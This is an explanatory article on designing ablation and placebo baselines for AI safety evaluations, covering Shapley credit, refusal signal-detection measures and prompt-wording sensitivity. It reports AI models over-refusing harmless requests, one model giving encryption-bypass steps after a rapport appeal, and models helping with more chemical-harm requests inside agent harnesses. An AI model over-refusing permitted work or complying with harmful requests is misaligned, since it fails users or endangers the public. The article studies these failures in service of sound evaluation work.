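# Ablation Baselines in AI Safety Evaluation

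## What an ablation study compares

An ablation study removes parts of a system, one or several at a time, to find out which of them matter. In AI safety, the system is usually a language model together with whatever its developers have added to make it behave better, such as a written instruction that precedes every request, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, a second model that checks the main one's work, or extra training examples. Developers tend to test these additions as a package. If the model then helps with fewer harmful requests, the package works, but the test doesn't show which additions were responsible.

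The intervention is the whole safety measure under test, and a component is any part of it that a researcher can remove or replace separately. Researchers have some choice in how they divide an intervention into components. A five-paragraph safety prompt can count as one component or as five, and the finer division gives more exact answers but requires more runs. These answers matter in practice because extra model calls cost money on every request, and a developer who credits the wrong component will carry it over to the next system.

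### Where the method comes from

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, introduced the word "ablation" to the field in a 1975 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. The term comes from biology, where an experimenter removes part of an organism and observes which functions are lost. Newell borrowed it because engineers design each component deliberately but still do not know what it contributes to the whole. The method requires a system that keeps running with a part missing. Many early AI programs failed when a part was removed, so researchers replaced the part with a crude substitute, such as an exhaustive search in place of a clever one.

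Psychotherapy researchers had the same problem, since a course of therapy also combines several elements. They run "dismantling studies", which compare a full treatment with a version that lacks at least one element, and "additive studies", which add an element to an existing treatment. Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, describe the best-known dismantling study, a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression that Jacobson and colleagues published in 1996. It had three arms of 50 patients. The first received the full treatment, which consisted of behavioural activation (scheduling worthwhile activities), cognitive restructuring (learning to challenge negative thoughts) and work on deep-seated beliefs. The second received activation and restructuring, and the third received only activation. Outcomes did not differ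 significantly between the arms, and some observers concluded that behavioural activation alone is enough.

Watkins and Newbold object that the trial tested only three of the eight possible combinations of three elements, and that all three included behavioural activation. Because every patient received it, the trial could not measure its effect. The trial was also small. They report an estimate that a trial needs 274 people per arm to detect the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

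*Are the parts as good as the whole?* (2013) later pooled 66 component studies and analysed the dismantling and additive ones separately, which an earlier meta-analysis had not done. Separating them makes sense because adding a part to almost nothing can have a very different effect from removing it from a nearly complete treatment.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that authors often propose many changes at once without testing them separately. Sometimes a single change produced the whole gain, but readers come away believing that they need all of them. In one of their examples, Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of published improvements. The original papers had credited new network designs, but the gains came from better tuning of the settings that a developer picks before training. With equal tuning, a plain design that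 had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt nevertheless call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and point to robustness checks and close study of a system's errors as other routes.

### The comparisons and their questions

A model might have two additions, a safety prompt and a filter. The safety prompt is a paragraph of instructions placed in front of every request. The filter reads each draft answer and blocks any that looks dangerous.

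The no-framework baseline is the same model on the same tasks with no part of the intervention. Comparing it with the full system shows whether the intervention as a whole has any effect. Every evaluation should include this comparison, but it is also the one most favorable to the intervention, because it attributes the effect of every difference between the two versions to the intervention, including longer input and additional computation. Waiting-list controls in therapy research are a close parallel. According to *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, waiting-list and no-treatment controls lead researchers to overestimate how well a therapy works, and they are unsuitable for isolating the effects of its components.

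A partial baseline includes only some of the intervention's components. It measures how well a simpler version of the intervention would work. An intervention that combines a prompt and a filter has only two partial baselines, the prompt alone and the filter alone, but one with more components has many.

A leave-one-out ablation removes exactly one component from the full intervention. It measures what the developer would lose by dropping that component and keeping everything else. An add-one-in comparison adds exactly one component to the no-framework baseline, which measures what that component can do by itself. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for beginning researchers, uses "add-one-in" differently, to mean adding components one after another until the system is complete. In such a sequence, as when an agent gains its safety modules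 one by one, each gain depends on the components already added.

A placebo control replaces a component's supposedly active content but keeps its form and size. The safety prompt could be replaced with a paragraph of equal length about gardening, and the filter with one that blocks the same share of answers at random. This tests whether the content matters or whether anything in its place would have had the same effect. Krishnamachari describes a related test, the component swap, which replaces a specially designed component with a simple off-the-shelf one to see whether the special design was worth the effort.

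Placebo therapies are hard to design. Watkins and Newbold point out that a sham therapy with a fully convincing rationale is apt to become a real therapy. Sham therapies also tend to differ from real ones in the number and length of sessions or in the therapist's training. They cite a meta-analysis in which active treatments had a negligible advantage over placebos with the same structure, but a larger one over placebos with a different structure.

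That result is a good reason to use a matched budget, which gives the baseline the same computation, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), data or tuning effort as the intervention. This comparison tests whether the design adds anything beyond the resources it uses. If a safety system calls the model three times per request, the fair baseline is a plain model that also gets three attempts and a simple way to choose among them. Melis and colleagues overturned a series of published results by matching the tuning effort alone.

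A factorial design tests a system with every combination of its components present or absent. A prompt and a filter give four versions: neither, prompt only, filter only, and both. Comparing these versions shows how the effect of each component depends on which others are present. The interaction between two components is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

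Even a factorial design tests only the effects of the components it varies. *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students* reports a trial in which researchers randomly switched five therapeutic skills on or off in an app. Depression scores fell in every group, but no skill made a significant difference, and the estimated effects were negligible, between −0.04 and 0.06 standard deviations. If the app helped the students more than the passing of eight weeks alone would have, the benefit probably came from something all the groups shared.

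### A worked example: parts that overlap

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester sends a fixed set of harmful requests to the system and measures the share it complies with, known as the attack success rate. With no protection, the rate is 40%. It falls to 12% with the prompt alone, 10% with the filter alone, and 8% with both.

The add-one-in comparison and the leave-one-out ablation can give very different results for the same prompt and filter, even when both are done correctly. The add-one-in comparison starts from 40%, the rate with neither part. The prompt alone lowers the rate by 28 points and the filter alone lowers it by 30, so both look excellent. The leave-one-out ablation starts from 8%, the rate with both parts. Removing the prompt raises the rate to 10% and removing the filter raises it to 12%, so both look nearly useless, at 2 and 4 points. A careless reader of the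 ablation figures might delete both parts, which would return the rate to 40%.

Neither set of figures works as a division of credit, because neither adds up to the 32 points that the full intervention removes. The add-one-in figures total 58 points, which is more than the 40 there were to remove, and the leave-one-out figures total 6. The interaction is 32 − 58 = −26 points.

Suppose the bare model complies with 40 out of 100 requests, and each part stops the same requests whether or not the other part is there. The prompt alone stops 28 of the 40, the filter alone stops 30, and together they stop 32, so there must be 26 requests that either part would stop. Only the prompt stops another 2, only the filter stops another 4, and 8 get through. Leave-one-out attributes 2 requests to the prompt and 4 to the filter. It attributes the other 26 to neither, because when one part is removed, the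 other still stops them.

Leave-one-out ablation can mislead when parts duplicate each other. Two identical copies of an effective filter would each score zero, because the other copy still does the filtering. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) note this problem for groups of cooperating AI agents in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. The zero scores correctly indicate that the developer can remove one copy, but it would be dangerous to conclude that both can go. In safety work, the duplication is often deliberate. A developer may add a filter in case somebody finds a wording that defeats the prompt, and a test set without such wordings will undervalue that filter.

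The Shapley value is one way to divide the 32 points without double counting. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to share the gains of a joint undertaking among its members. It is the average of what a component contributes across every possible order of adding the components to the system. With two components, there are two orders. If the prompt is added first, it removes 28 points and leaves 4 for the filter. If the filter is added first, it removes 30 and leaves 2 for the prompt. The prompt's average is (28 + 2) / 2 = 15 and the filter's is (30 + 4) / 2 = 17, which add up to 32. Of the hundred requests, the 26 shared ones are split evenly, 13 to each component.

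For n components, the value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of components that does not contain i, |S| is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the reduction that S achieves. The right-hand bracket is what i adds to S. The left-hand one is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley values are the only division of credit with four properties: the credits sum to the total, components with identical contributions get identical credit, a component that never adds anything gets none, and the credits from two separate scores add up when a researcher adds the scores.

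A negative interaction can occur even when the parts don't interfere with each other. In the example, the prompt alone leaves 30% of the bare model's rate (12 out of 40) and the filter alone leaves 25% (10 out of 40). If they worked independently, both together would leave 30% of 25%, or 7.5%, of the bare model's rate, which is a rate of 3%. That reduction of 37 points would still be less than the 58 points from adding the separate reductions, because a request that both parts would stop counts only once. The actual rate of 8% is higher than 3%, which indicates that the prompt and the filter tend to catch and miss the same requests.

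### Parts that work only together

Now suppose the rates are 40% with neither component, 39% with the prompt alone, 38% with the filter alone and 10% with both. A developer who tests the components one at a time sees gains of 1 and 2 points and discards both. In a leave-one-out test, removing the prompt raises the rate by 28 points and removing the filter raises it by 29. This could happen if the prompt makes the model put a fixed warning phrase before dangerous material and the filter looks for that phrase, so that each does little without the other.

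| | Parts that overlap | Parts that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 40% | 40% |
| Prompt only | 12% | 39% |
| Filter only | 10% | 38% |
| Both | 8% | 10% |
| Add-one-in gain (prompt, filter) | 28, 30 | 1, 2 |
| Leave-one-out loss (prompt, filter) | 2, 4 | 28, 29 |
| Shapley value (prompt, filter) | 15, 17 | 14.5, 15.5 |
| Interaction | −26 | +27 |

The Shapley values in the two columns are almost equal, but the sensible advice differs. A developer short of money can keep just one of two overlapping parts and lose little, whereas keeping just one of two parts that work only together is a waste. Shapley values are therefore a poor guide to what to remove unless the interaction is reported with them.

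*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives an extreme version. It describes a small network with two on-off inputs that produces a large output when exactly one of them is on. A standard method that scores each input separately gives the same scores when both are on as when both are off. Only the interaction term shows that the two inputs' effects cancel when both are on. Likewise, a safety prompt and a filter would each have a Shapley value of zero if each helped alone but they cancelled each other's effects when combined.

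Sometimes the effects of two components nearly add up. *SAVOIR* (2026), a method for training conversational agents in social skills, combines a component that values each remark by playing the conversation forward with one that divides credit among the remarks. Alone, they raised the agent's goal score by 3.1% and 4.2%. Together they raised it by 7.5%, close to the sum of 7.3%, so leave-one-out and add-one-in give almost the same answer. Establishing this required testing the agent with neither component, with each alone, and with both.

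### The number of conditions

Each component is either present or absent, so testing every combination of k components takes 2^k versions of the system, which is 4 for two components, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. A leave-one-out study needs only k + 2 versions, namely the full system, the bare model and one version for each component removed. For ten components that is 12 versions, which largely explains why researchers so often settle for this design.

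In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common parts of an AI agent, a model that works through a task in several steps. The parts were planning instructions, tool use, a working memory, a format for structured reasoning, and a self-check after each step. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose answers draw on several documents, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.047 with none of these parts and 0.210 with all five, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.284 with tool use alone, a combination that a leave-one-out study would not have tested.

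In Liu's table, whether structured reasoning looks valuable or harmful also depends on the baseline. Removing it from the full agent lowers the score from 0.210 to 0.142, but adding it to the agent that has only tools lowers the score from 0.284 to 0.217. The Shapley values are 0.177 for tool use, 0.028 for structured reasoning, 0.004 for the self-check, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. They sum to 0.164, which is the difference in score between the bare model and the full agent, within rounding.

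The full agent might have done worse than the simple one because every component adds text to the prompt. Liu tested this with a placebo, replacing the components with meaningless padding of the same length. Agents with two and four real components scored 0.198 and 0.177, while the padded versions scored 0.031 and 0.024. However, the padded scores fall within the range of the versions without tool use (0 to 0.099), so the padding seems to have replaced the tool instructions as well. A placebo that kept the tools and padded only the rest would better test the effect of length.

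Some designs need fewer runs than testing every combination. A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. Watkins and Newbold describe their own trial of online therapy, which tests seven components on 767 adults in 32 conditions instead of the 128 that a full design would need. A fractional design has to assume that interactions among many components are negligible, because it cannot separate them from simpler effects. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimates Shapley values for an agent's tools from a random sample of tool subsets, which reduces the number of runs but adds sampling error.

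Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns, partly to save computation and partly because removing one agent changes the messages that later agents receive, so the reduced system differs from the original by more than the missing agent. Their method uses the record of a single run to trace which statements supported the final answer. In a medical question-answering test with three agents, it used 85.7% fewer model calls than the exhaustive calculation, and its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.81 with the exhaustive ranking. However, the tracing relies on a language model's judgement of which statement supports which. The method also describes only how one answer came about, so a developer who wants to know what would happen without a given agent still has to remove that agent.

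### Repeated runs and error bars

Language models usually choose each word at random, weighted by probability, so a model can refuse a request in one run and help with it in the next. *llmSHAP* (2025) therefore treats each condition's score as something to estimate from several samples, and warns that some defining properties of the Shapley value can fail when the outputs are random. For instance, two identical components could receive different credit by chance.

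Liu's data show how much an ablation score can depend on luck. The 32 scores come from one random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Liu then repeated some of the versions with ten seeds. The main finding held, as tool use alone averaged 0.233 against 0.177 for the full agent and scored higher with eight of the ten seeds. But the version with everything except memory, which came third in the single run with 0.254, averaged 0.170 over ten seeds, the lowest of the eleven versions Liu lists. The interaction between structured reasoning and the self-check, in an agent with tools, is 0.126 in the single run but 0.045 when calculated from the averages. An interaction combines four noisy scores instead of the two in a simple comparison, so it needs more data to reach the same precision. Liu also reports that a model with no interactions predicted left-out versions better than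 one with a term for every pair, and that none of the 20 most striking reversals is individually significant after correction for the number of tests. The change of sign for structured reasoning may well be real, but one seed is weak evidence for it.

If the invented example used 100 requests per condition, a measured rate of 8% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 points either way. That is precise enough to detect the 28-point reduction from the prompt alone, but not the 2-point reduction it adds in the full system. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 8% and 10%, a tester needs about 3,200 requests per condition if the two conditions use different requests. About 400 are enough if both use the same requests and the prompt only ever turns compliance into refusal. A leave-one-out table that shows no significant losses on a few hundred unpaired requests is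 therefore weak evidence that the parts contribute nothing.

Krishnamachari recommends such pairing, with the interval computed for the difference itself, and at least ten seeds per configuration, preferably thirty. In the tutorial, Krishnamachari also warns against treating repeated answers to the same request as independent. Sending 20 requests 50 times each yields 1,000 answers but still tests only 20 requests, so an error bar that assumes 1,000 independent answers will be far too narrow. Running more comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. At the usual 5% threshold, a test will find an effect one time in twenty when there is none, and a factorial design with five components has 80 pairs of versions that differ in a single component.

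### Parts inside the model

Prompts and filters sit outside the model. Some safety methods read or alter what happens within it, and there the components are numbers.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which transforms it. The numbers the model computes while processing a text are its activations. Unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, activations depend on the text. At a given layer and token, the activations form a vector h, often with thousands of entries. A researcher with access to the model can record h or overwrite it during a run, so a component can be a whole layer or a single direction in h. An activation can't be left blank, so a researcher who removes one must choose a value to replace it.

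A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, h. It computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, and converts the result into a probability, such as the probability that the model is giving a deceptive answer. The researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive answers, labels them, and fits w and b. This takes very little computation. If the probe works on new texts, h contains the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

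A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents activations using a few active features out of many. An encoder turns h into a much longer list f in which nearly all the entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from f. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping the number of active features low, often through a penalty on their total size. Researchers hope each feature will match one recognisable concept, such as a language or a kind of request, without anyone labelling examples beforehand. Because the reconstruction is never perfect, replacing h with ĥ changes the model's behaviour somewhat even before a researcher removes any features. The fair baseline for removing a feature is therefore the model with the autoencoder in place.

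A steering vector is a direction v that a researcher adds to a model's activations h to change its behaviour, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers commonly compute v by averaging the activations over texts that show some behaviour, such as refusal, and subtracting the average over texts that do not. The output doesn't change if α is too small and becomes nonsense if it is too large. At strengths in between, adding a vector in almost any direction may disturb the model enough to change its answers, so a random vector of the same length is a natural control.

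## Safety prompts: the content or the mere presence of a prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to set the model's role and rules. Adding safety rules to it takes minutes and needs no training, so a safety prompt is the natural alternative to any more complex safety module. The usual test is to send harmful requests to the model with and without the rules and count the refusals. If the model refuses more often with the rules, the developer attributes the increase to them.

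That conclusion can be wrong in two ways. The model may refuse more requests of every kind without recognising harm any better, which only a test that includes harmless requests can show. The wording of the rules may also matter less than the developer thinks, because any long, serious paragraph might make the model more cautious, and checking for this requires a placebo control.

### Refusing more and refusing better

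Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists worked out in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one particular answer. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the refusal rate on harmless ones. The theory assumes that every request gives the model some impression of harm, and that the model refuses when the impression passes a threshold. The impressions follow one bell curve for harmful requests and another, equally wide, for harmless ones. Two quantities then describe the model's behaviour:

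d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it is 0 for a model that refuses both kinds of request equally often. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

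Suppose a developer tries two safety prompts on the same model, with these invented results:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Prompt A | 95% | 31% | 2.14 | −0.57 |
| Prompt B | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |

A baseline scored only on harmful requests would show the same improvement for both prompts, with the attack success rate falling from 20% to 5%. But prompt A leaves d′ near 2.1. Across 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, it adds 15 correct refusals and 21 mistaken ones, so the model refuses more often without getting better at telling the two kinds apart. A developer who fears dangerous answers far more than needless refusals might still want prompt A, though almost any instruction to be stricter could have had the same effect.

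Youden's J, which is H − F, is a simpler measure and needs no bell curves. In the example, it falls from 0.70 to 0.64 with prompt A and rises from 0.70 to 0.85 with prompt B. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used J to compare 19 models on 141 protein-design requests, arranged in sets of three that differ only in how dangerous the target protein is. Grok 4.20 was best at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, with a J of 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions of the same model, because it refused more harmless requests but no more of the dangerous ones.

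### What changes when the system prompt changes

The largest test of this kind on system prompts appeared in November 2026. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, wrote eight families of prompts, each built around one priority:

- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- asking for clarification
- relying on evidence
- putting higher-level instructions first
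- distrusting instructions inside quoted text
- offering safe alternatives
- treating harmful text as material to analyse

Each family has three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only names the priority, an explicit one states when it applies, and an explicit prompt with a fallback adds what to do in doubtful cases. Each level has three paraphrases, which gives 72 prompts, or 73 conditions with the no-prompt baseline.

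They tested 13 models, ten of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and three proprietary: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models were given 600 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones from two public test sets, HarmBench and XSTest. The harmless requests touch on sensitive subjects so that an overcautious model will refuse them. A wider analysis of behaviour used conflicting instructions from a third set, IHEval. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled each response from its text alone, without the prompt or the request, using six labels that included compliance, refusal and clarification. Only responses labelled as refusals count towards H and F.

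The table gives each factor's partial eta-squared, which is the share of the variation the factor explains after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The choice of model therefore matters far more than the choice of prompt, and prompts mostly move the threshold, c. The average c was 0.553 with prompts about answering and 0.302 with prompts about refusing, and it was lower with prompts about refusing in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals from about 74% to 82% on harmful requests and from about 4% to 7% on harmless ones. Replacing vague prompts with explicit ones that had a fallback lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 but barely changed d′, which rose from 2.36 to 2.41.

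Oddly, the prompts about answering directly gave the highest d′, 2.46, against 2.28 for clarification and 2.25 for evidence. The scoring may explain part of this. Answering a harmful request with a clarifying question does not help anyone do harm, but the analysis counts it as a failure to refuse. Clarification prompts raised the share of such questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, so they were bound to score worse.

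The automated labels are also imperfect. One human rater agreed with them on 72 of 105 responses from the proprietary models. They matched 18 of the 21 responses the rater considered refusals, but only 5 of the 27 the rater considered safe alternatives. Six of those 27 were labeled "refusal", so prompts that encourage safe alternatives may also have made the refusal count less accurate.

The proprietary models add little to the main result, because cost limited them to 28–30 XSTest requests each. The set common to all 13 models has 20 harmless requests and only 8 harmful ones. Since z(100%) is infinite, Gupta and Tanwisuth replace each raw rate with (refusals + 0.5) / (requests + 1), a standard correction that *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) also uses to score models' predictions of their own refusals. With three paraphrases pooled, a model that makes no mistakes on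 the common set gets a d′ of about 4.5. If it complies with a single harmful request under all three paraphrases, d′ drops to about 3.5, a change nearly five times the largest gap between prompt families. But the pattern also holds among the ten open models alone, where prompt family explains 0.063 of the variation in d′ and 0.360 of the variation in c, while clarity explains 0.002 and 0.260, respectively.

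These results are good evidence that a prompt's content moves the threshold. They are weaker evidence about the effect of having a prompt at all, because the main statistical tests leave out the no-prompt baseline, which has no clarity levels, and the design has no placebo. Clarity is also confounded with length. In the refusal family, one vague prompt has 4 words and one with a fallback has 38. The fallback versions in most families also mention refusing or declining, so the extra refusals could come from added length or talk of refusal as easily as from clarity.

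The prompt family about quoted text is the closest thing to a placebo in the set. Its rules don't apply to a plain harmful request, so comparing it with the no-prompt baseline would give a first estimate of the effect of merely having a prompt.

Work on the models' internals also suggests that safety wording has a limited effect. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compared activations across 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Safety prompts barely changed activations in the middle layers, whereas prompts that assign a persona or an output format changed them a great deal. A linear probe could still detect every type of prompt at every layer. The depth of the internal change correlated with the size of the change in behaviour (0.761).

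Some models nevertheless react strongly to strict instructions. Weidener and colleagues gave five models 36 of their requests under four conditions:

- no system prompt
- a researcher persona that mentions professional judgement about risk
- an assurance that the user is a credentialed scientist
- an instruction to refuse when in doubt

Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three, mostly because of the instruction to refuse. The Anthropic models varied less because most of their refusals in this test came from a content filter in the company's interface, which the system prompt doesn't control. Since the prompt and the filter can block the same requests, a developer who measures the prompt's effect with the filter on will get a figure that doesn't apply to the model alone.

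### Placebo prompts

A placebo prompt should match the safety prompt in tone, position and layout as well as length. Its content can be irrelevant, such as gardening advice in the same firm imperatives, or generic, such as an instruction to read carefully and answer professionally. If the safety prompt does no better than the gardening advice, its content adds nothing. If it does better than the gardening advice but not the generic instruction, its specific rules add nothing beyond a general call for care.

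*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a generic placebo to test a reminder not to see correlations where none exist. The placebo is roughly as long as the reminder and tells the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. The reminder shifted the model's sparse-autoencoder features in the intended direction, while the placebo produced smaller or inconsistent shifts, so length and general instruction cannot explain the whole effect.

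Many safety studies lack a control for the mere presence of extra text. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a test of agents that can call software tools, adds a 48-word safety paragraph, a 22-word encouragement to use tools, or, in the neutral condition, nothing to the same base prompt. If the safety paragraph reduces forbidden tool calls, the design shows that the paragraph works, but not whether its rules or simply the added text caused the reduction.

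*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of program repair, has the strictest design. Small models try to fix their own faulty code using an error report. One control keeps the task, the layout and the report's format, and changes only whether the reported error is true. Under the preregistered plan, the content gets credit only if the real report outperforms every control. The real and false reports still do not match exactly in token count or vocabulary, and a perfect match is probably impossible because changing a text's meaning also changes its words.

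Placebo text that doesn't affect a model's behavior is harder to write than it looks. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every safety-training response. The phrase has nothing to do with safety, yet models trained with it refused more harmless requests than models trained on the same responses without it. The models probably learned to associate the phrase with refusal because it was repeated throughout training. A system prompt added only at test time should carry less of this risk.

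Personas pose a similar problem. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models and found that each of two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. The personas' traits may have caused the drop, or having any assigned role may have been enough. Testing a persona that consists only of a name would help to distinguish these explanations, but nobody has run that condition.

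The same question arises for prompts that developers use only during training. In inoculation prompting, a developer trains a model on examples of an unwanted behaviour with a prompt that openly requests it, then removes the prompt before the model is used. Developers hope the model will tie the behaviour to the prompt instead of learning it as a habit. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows that a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can also stop a learned trait from appearing once the prompt is gone. Comparing inoculation prompting only with training that uses no prompt therefore overstates the effect of the request itself.

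The content of a prompt still has some effect when researchers control for the mere presence of one. Anthropic found that irrelevant changes to training prompts had a much smaller effect than an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples, from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. It also reports that prompts that elicit the trait outperformed placebo prompts.

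A placebo can also do harm, which makes the real intervention look better than it is. Ming (2025), in *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation*, used a language model to simulate the lives of 2,500 fictional people. Some copies of each person received a prompt about treating setbacks as opportunities to learn. The others received a sham prompt that had the same opening but made their main goal to describe their thoughts and feelings about each event in detail, "without focusing on solutions or future actions". The sham prompt is well worded because it keeps the form and the introspection but removes the coping strategy.

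With training at age six, 11.1% of the simulated people died by 65, compared with 20.2% with the sham. Ming warns that the sham could have inflated this effect, because dwelling on feelings without looking for solutions is rumination, a known contributor to depression. Pilot runs without any prompt did not differ significantly from the sham, which is somewhat reassuring, but a pilot may be too small to detect a moderate difference. Full-size tests should include both a sham and a no-prompt condition, because comparing them would show whether the sham itself has an effect.

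### A prompt with the tests still missing

*Verified Relational Alignment* (Diamond, 2025) compared a standard prompt, which asks the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, with a much more elaborate one. The second prompt tells the model that it and the user are "cosmic kin" made of matter from the same stars. It also asks the model to look for the strongest counterargument to its own claims, firmly forbids helping with harm, and describes trust as a reason to challenge the user. Diamond ran one ten-turn conversation per prompt on each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

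The conditions differed on safety in only one response. At the sixth turn, the user appealed to their good rapport with the model and asked for the steps to bypass encryption. Llama complied under the standard prompt and refused under the new one, while Mistral refused under both. Diamond concludes that well-structured trust can strengthen safety boundaries.

One response per condition is not enough to support that conclusion. Diamond sampled the replies randomly at a temperature of 0.7. If Llama had a 50% chance of complying under each prompt, a pair of conversations would produce this result a quarter of the time.

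More runs would not identify the cause, because the prompts differ in both length and content. The new prompt has about 320 words and the standard one about 115. The new prompt also has a line that makes the refusal rule independent of "rapport or trust level", which is the pressure that the sixth turn applies. A simple add-one-in comparison would add this line to the standard prompt, which lacks it. If Llama then refused as reliably as with the full prompt, neither the stars nor the partnership would be needed to get that result on this test.

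A reader of the post asked what would happen if the kinship passage were different or absent. Diamond agreed that ablations were the critical next step and listed several: the prompt without cosmic kinship, the prompt without the search for counterarguments, single principles alone, and a standard prompt of matched length. These cover the main alternatives. Because the prompt repeats its central rule in several places, testing single principles alone will probably be more informative than removing one part at a time.

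### How many wordings a condition needs

Each condition in these studies, such as "a prompt about refusing", can be worded in many ways. If scores change a great deal with the wording alone, comparing one safety prompt with one placebo may measure the effect of the wording rather than the safety content.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured such movement for a related kind of prompt, the instructions to the model that judges whether a response is harmful. Zhang collected responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with 12 different prompts. The prompts differed in whether they had the judge assess a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

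The deliberate differences between prompts shifted the average rate of harmful responses by only 2 to 3 points. Rewording a prompt within the same combination moved a model's rate by 10.8 points on average, and by 20.1 points for DeepSeek V3. The responses were identical, so all of this variation is measurement error or disagreement about what counts as harm. The rate varied most for copyright requests, by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, and did not vary for harassment requests.

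These figures allow a rough estimate of how many wordings each condition needs. For DeepSeek V3, the most sensitive of the six models, the wordings within a combination have a standard deviation of about 9 points. With three wordings per condition, the difference between two conditions then has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a test could reliably detect only a very large effect. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference takes about 13 wordings per condition, and a 5-point difference takes about 50. For GPT-4.1, whose rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 prompts, three would be plenty. A tester can run a small pilot to find out how much a model's rate varies with wording. Safety prompts may vary more or less than judge prompts, and Gupta and Tanwisuth's results don't show which, because they pool the three paraphrases in each condition before computing d′ and c.

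Sending more requests does not solve this problem. Ten thousand requests under one wording give a precise estimate for that wording but no information about other wordings, just as repeated answers to one request provide little information about other requests.

Pairing similar wordings removes much of the variation, because Zhang's third wordings usually gave the highest rates, whichever combination they belonged to. For DeepSeek V3 under claim-by-claim judging, removing the expert persona raised the harmful rate by 5.8, 4.5 and 1.8 points in the three pairs, even though the rates for the wordings with the persona ranged from 13.3% to 33.3%. A tester of safety prompts can do the same by writing a dozen templates and putting the real rules and the placebo text into each.

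## The same model with and without an agent harness

An agent harness is the set of prompts, tools and software that turns a language model into an agent. Developers sometimes add modules to make an agent safer, but most parts of a harness are meant to make the model more capable. The harness doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer might expect the model to refuse the same requests with or without it. Checking this requires comparing the agent with the no-framework baseline, which here is the model without the harness.

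### Four models in five scientific harnesses

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, made this comparison for chemistry. They put four GPT models into five harnesses built for chemical and biomedical research, and sent each combination 50 requests for ways to make a compound more harmful, repeating each request three times. A request counted as a success for the attacker if GPT-5.5, judging under three different sets of instructions, found at least one of the three answers harmful.

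Their main measure is the change in attack success rate:

ΔASR = ASR(harness) − ASR(bare model)

Both rates come from the same model and the same requests, so a positive value means the model helps with more harmful requests inside the harness. The table gives the rates for direct requests, with no attempt to trick the model.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
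| Bare model | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
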